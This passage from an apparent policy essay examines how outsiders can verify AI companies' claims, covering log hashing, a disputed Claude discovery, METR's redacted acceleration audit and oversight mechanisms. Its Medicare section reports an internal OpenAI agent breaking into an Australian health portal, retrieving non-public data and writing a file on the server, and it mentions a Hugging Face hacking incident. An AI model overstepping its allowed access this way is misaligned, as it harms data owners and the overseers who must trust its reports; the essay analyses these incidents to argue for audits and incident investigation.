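A plain hash can reveal a short message, because anyone could hash "yes", "no" and "approved" and see which result matches. The software should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each message before hashing it, and erase the salt along with the message. Nobody can then connect the remaining 32-byte hash to any text by guessing. European regulators tend to treat a hash as personal data for as long as someone can link it to a person, so the developer should also remove the account name from the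 entry. To erase backups as well, a developer can encrypt each conversation with its own key and later destroy the key, which makes all the copies unreadable at once.

Redaction works in a similar way. If the developer hashes each field of an entry separately, it can black out a customer's name and supply the hash of the name in its place. The recipient can still confirm that the developer hasn't altered the rest of the entry. Names inside a prompt are harder to redact this way because the software must first divide the text into small pieces. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the more than 19 billion redactions in OpenAI's first production would have taken up to about 600 gigabytes. They would have proved that OpenAI had only covered words, not rewritten them, but they wouldn't have shown whether it had good reason to cover the publishers' names.

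Developers should record each deletion in a separate entry with the date and the reason, such as a user's request or the 30-day limit. These entries would help distinguish routine expiry, which removes everything before a certain date, from selective deletion to hide a problem, which leaves scattered gaps. A developer could give a false reason, but a sample of users could confirm whether they had asked for their chats to be deleted. In a case like the publishers', both sides would know how many of the chosen chats had been deleted, and the judge could see whether each deletion came before or after the duty to preserve that chat began.

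## Outside checks of claims about frontier models

Hashes and receipts help only people who can get the log. In the fall of 2026, a biologist from the University of Copenhagen, a committee of the British Parliament and the Australian government all had reason to check what an AI company had said about its models. None appears to have sued, so they couldn't use discovery.

### Who found the enzyme system?

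The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputed Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026). In it, the company said Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then chose 3,500 systems for closer study and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic named the disputed system ART. Earlier studies had identified its enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the partner gene beside it and the long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. As of October, nobody knew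 what the system does.

Mestre used Claude extensively while finishing his doctorate and kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre considers Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to a New York Times story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

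Each possible explanation would leave different records, and Anthropic holds most of them.

| What may have happened | Records that would test it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Mestre described the system first | His dated chats and drafts | Mestre and Anthropic |
| Claude learned of it from his chats during training | The training data and the training setting on his account | Anthropic |
| Someone on the biology team read his chats | Records of staff access to his account | Anthropic |
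| Anthropic's scientists steered the agents toward it | All the prompts, any earlier searches, and staff messages | Anthropic |
| The agents found it in the DNA data by themselves | The traces of all the agents | Anthropic |

Who came first should be the easiest point to settle. Mestre can download his chats, and if he hasn't deleted them, Anthropic's copy would confirm the dates. A specialist could then compare his drafts with the paper Anthropic's team posted in October. But an earlier date wouldn't prove that the agents used his work, because two groups can notice the same repeats in the same viruses.

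Anthropic's reported denial about training doesn't quite match its consumer policy, under which it trains on chats if the user allows it. The company may have meant only the model that ran the search. If Mestre had allowed training, a search of the training data for his name might find nothing, because Anthropic de-identifies that data. An examiner would have to look for distinctive phrases or DNA sequences from his drafts. The examiner could also ask the same model version, without access to the database, what lies beside the enzyme. An answer that described the repeats would suggest that the model had learned about them in training, but it would not show whose work they came from.

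The staff access records would help only if they cover Mestre's account. Anthropic has described a log that reviewers can't alter, which covers data it must hold on its most capable models, but Mestre may have used older ones.

Mestre's own theory is about how much people steered the agents, and "high-level direction" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. A prompt that told the agents to look for repeats next to reverse transcriptases would already contain much of the discovery. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. An examiner would also need records of any unsuccessful searches. If the team had tried ten prompts and published the results of one, the traces from that one could make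 the work look entirely autonomous. Anthropic published one agent's reaction to the DNA ("spectacular"), but a single excerpt that the company chose can't show how much people steered the work.

Mestre may be able to get some of the records through legal means. If the GDPR covers his account, he can ask for a copy of his personal data and how Anthropic used it. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, though generally not which employees. The agents' traces are not his personal data, so he would need a lawsuit to get them, perhaps for misuse of trade secrets. If he planned to sue in Denmark, he could ask an American court under 28 U.S.C. § 1782 to order Anthropic to produce evidence for the Danish case. The court could refuse, and Mestre would have trouble justifying the request because he says he can't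 show that anyone took his work.

The simplest route is through a journal, which could refuse to publish the paper until the authors released the prompts and traces. This would require no legal action. The usual objections to disclosure are weak here, because a search of a DNA database shouldn't contain customers' conversations, and Anthropic's laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that infect humans. The company might still want to withhold the agents' reasoning text, but the tool calls alone would show what the agents searched for and in what order.

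### What METR saw at Anthropic

The British committee wanted the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

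METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main published evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores into one number. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

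Readers can rerun benchmarks on the released models and check whether METR's conclusions follow from its published numbers. But the case for acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores rule that out, but nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce them.

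The 80% estimate is even harder to check. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the figure is 1.5. The difference matters because acceleration from AI could compound as the models improve. METR calls its own estimate substantially uncertain, and readers have little basis for a different one.

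Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It did both, reporting that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same data might well reach a different number.

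The assessment also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the effect at less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication of how close to a doubling the company thought the effect was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic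 had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27. The company refused on December 4. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He is right, although each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely.

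UK House of Commons committees can order people to produce papers, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666, and Anthropic's records are mostly in the United States. A congressional subpoena, which Mowshowitz recommends, would put more pressure on Anthropic because refusing to comply can be a crime. The FTC could also demand the evidence without suing first if it were investigating whether Anthropic had misled consumers.

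### The Medicare portal

Unlike the British committee, Australia's government owned the server that the agent broke into. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public.

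Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email, and that Services Australia waited until September 22 to ask OpenAI for details. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The government announced the breach on September 24 and said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese added that the agent had written files to an internal server. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) noted that day that OpenAI's published account mentioned health statistics and internal file names but did not corroborate Albanese's claim.

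However, OpenAI had already privately confirmed at least part of the allegation. In its September 10 email, the company told Services Australia that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". Albanese may have been referring to that file or to something more serious. A person who read only OpenAI's public account would have thought the company had confirmed none of the allegation. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported the email's contents after ministers released it.

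OpenAI's agent trace and Services Australia's server logs would together show most of what happened. The trace should show the agent's instructions, including whether anyone told it to get around barriers. The server logs should show what it requested and received. OpenAI wrote that it found "no evidence" of access to patients' records, but that finding depends on how complete the trace was and how well it was searched. The server logs could provide an independent check, if they survived the 12 weeks before anyone at the agency knew to save them. When a company reports a breach late, the victim can therefore lose its own evidence. OpenAI found the breach after nearly eight weeks, so it evidently keeps at least some records of internal runs for longer than the 30 days it keeps most API logs.

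OpenAI offered to give the agency "supporting evidence", but neither side appears to have said publicly whether this evidence included the trace. The tabled messages are useful for judging the government because they show who in Canberra knew about the breach and when, but they come from the government's files.

Forcing OpenAI to produce the trace could be slow. An agreement in force since 2024 lets Australian investigators send orders for data directly to American technology companies, but it bars orders that target Americans, including American companies. A request for OpenAI's own records would probably have to go through the older treaty on mutual legal assistance. That treaty requires a criminal investigation, and hacking offenses usually require intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone if the agent chose the method itself. A direct order from a regulator can also be slow, as shown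 by OpenAI's challenge to the order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

Voluntary incident reports also can cover only what the company finds. If OpenAI's review of billions of runs caught 95% of the break-ins, neither the company nor the victims would know about the rest. An outsider can't estimate that percentage without knowing how the review worked. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how agents behaved and reasoned in a July hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for the Medicare breach.

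### The terms of a voluntary audit

No law required Anthropic to give METR access, so their agreement determined what METR could see and publish. Such terms can change from one audit to the next, even for the same auditor.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could comment on what Anthropic had removed. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a February 2026 report that relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarized. METR saw some of that evidence through other projects and did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in it the evaluators could state that, except where they noted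 it, no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions. By November most of the key evidence was missing. The most likely reason is the difference in subject. The earlier study was about whether agents inside the companies might misbehave, and a competitor gains less from knowing that than from knowing what makes Anthropic's research faster.

Selection of material is a subtler problem, because an auditor can judge only the documents it receives. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which should let the team look for records nobody had thought, or wanted, to offer. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports for a Japanese news site that the team has six members, with company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff.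 The headline adds that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. The November assessment shows that the lack of a veto may mean little in practice. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but a right to redact evidence can leave readers unable to test them.

METR's access doesn't seem to have made it reluctant to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, criticizing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR more access afterward. Another company might have ended the arrangement, and a voluntary auditor could not have insisted on keeping its access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But an auditor that needs inside access depends on the company's goodwill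 even if it takes no money.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks people are demanding audits before the science is ready for them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She wants the evidence itself made public so that people can develop standards without relying on opaque judgment. This is a serious objection to treating METR's estimate as a verified fact. It applies much less to narrow questions, such as whether the wholesaler's agent asked before paying or whether OpenAI's agent wrote a file to a server. An auditor with a complete trace can answer those without new science.

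### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything mainly because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as its training methods and how much computing power they use. It also has a safety reason to keep information from competitors, because a recipe for faster AI research could speed up an industry that its chief executive has asked to slow down. Byrne instead concluded from the refusal that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't tell whether safety or competition explains a given redaction, since both would lead the company to black out the same page.

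User privacy is a good reason to withhold chats but a weak reason to redact METR's report, which is mostly about training runs, benchmarks and staff. Security and competition are reasons to let only trustworthy people see a document, while privacy is also a reason to show those people less of it, for example counts instead of conversations.

### Secure rooms, neutral experts and statutory auditors

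A secure review room lets outsiders read a document without keeping a copy. British MPs read the government's studies of Brexit's effects on industry this way in 2017. Byrne's committee could send a technical adviser to read METR's full report at Anthropic's London office and report whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Reading would be enough for that, but checking a claim about millions of logs takes computer searches. The publishers' complaints about OpenAI's inspection machines suggest that someone other than the company should control the equipment. A neutral person should also settle disputes over which notes may leave the room, because otherwise the company could redact the evidence again by blocking notes about it.

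During a lawsuit, the judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must report the findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. A judge can also appoint a special master under Rule 53 to supervise a complicated search. Either could examine the trade secrets and show the parties only the result. Under Cen and colleagues' access test, a developer could propose such an arrangement if it were as useful as the logs. In civil cases the parties normally pay the expert, and the judge decides each party's share. A $60,000 bill would be trivial in the publishers' case but nearly a third of the wholesaler's loss. Judges seldom appoint such experts, and they can't do so for Mestre or Byrne unless somebody sues.

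An auditor with a statutory right of access would not need to sue or be invited. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The companies must publish the audit report. They may remove confidential information from it, but must then send regulators the complete version and explain each removal. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have kept the same material out of METR's public report, but a regulator would have received the full text without having to ask.

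The platforms still choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. The law limits that incentive by barring fees that depend on the result and making platforms change auditors after ten years. A regulator could remove it by choosing the auditor and billing the company for the audit, but the regulator would have to find enough people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer.

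Annual audits are too slow for an incident like the Medicare breach, and aviation has a better model. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, wherever the manufacturer is based, and its investigators get the flight recorders. A similar agreement for AI agents would have entitled Australia to the trace of the June run as soon as OpenAI identified it. It would also have required OpenAI to notify the government promptly, while the portal's own logs were more likely to exist. Developers would have to keep traces of agents that can reach outside systems, ideally in a tamper-evident log, so that investigators have a record to examine.
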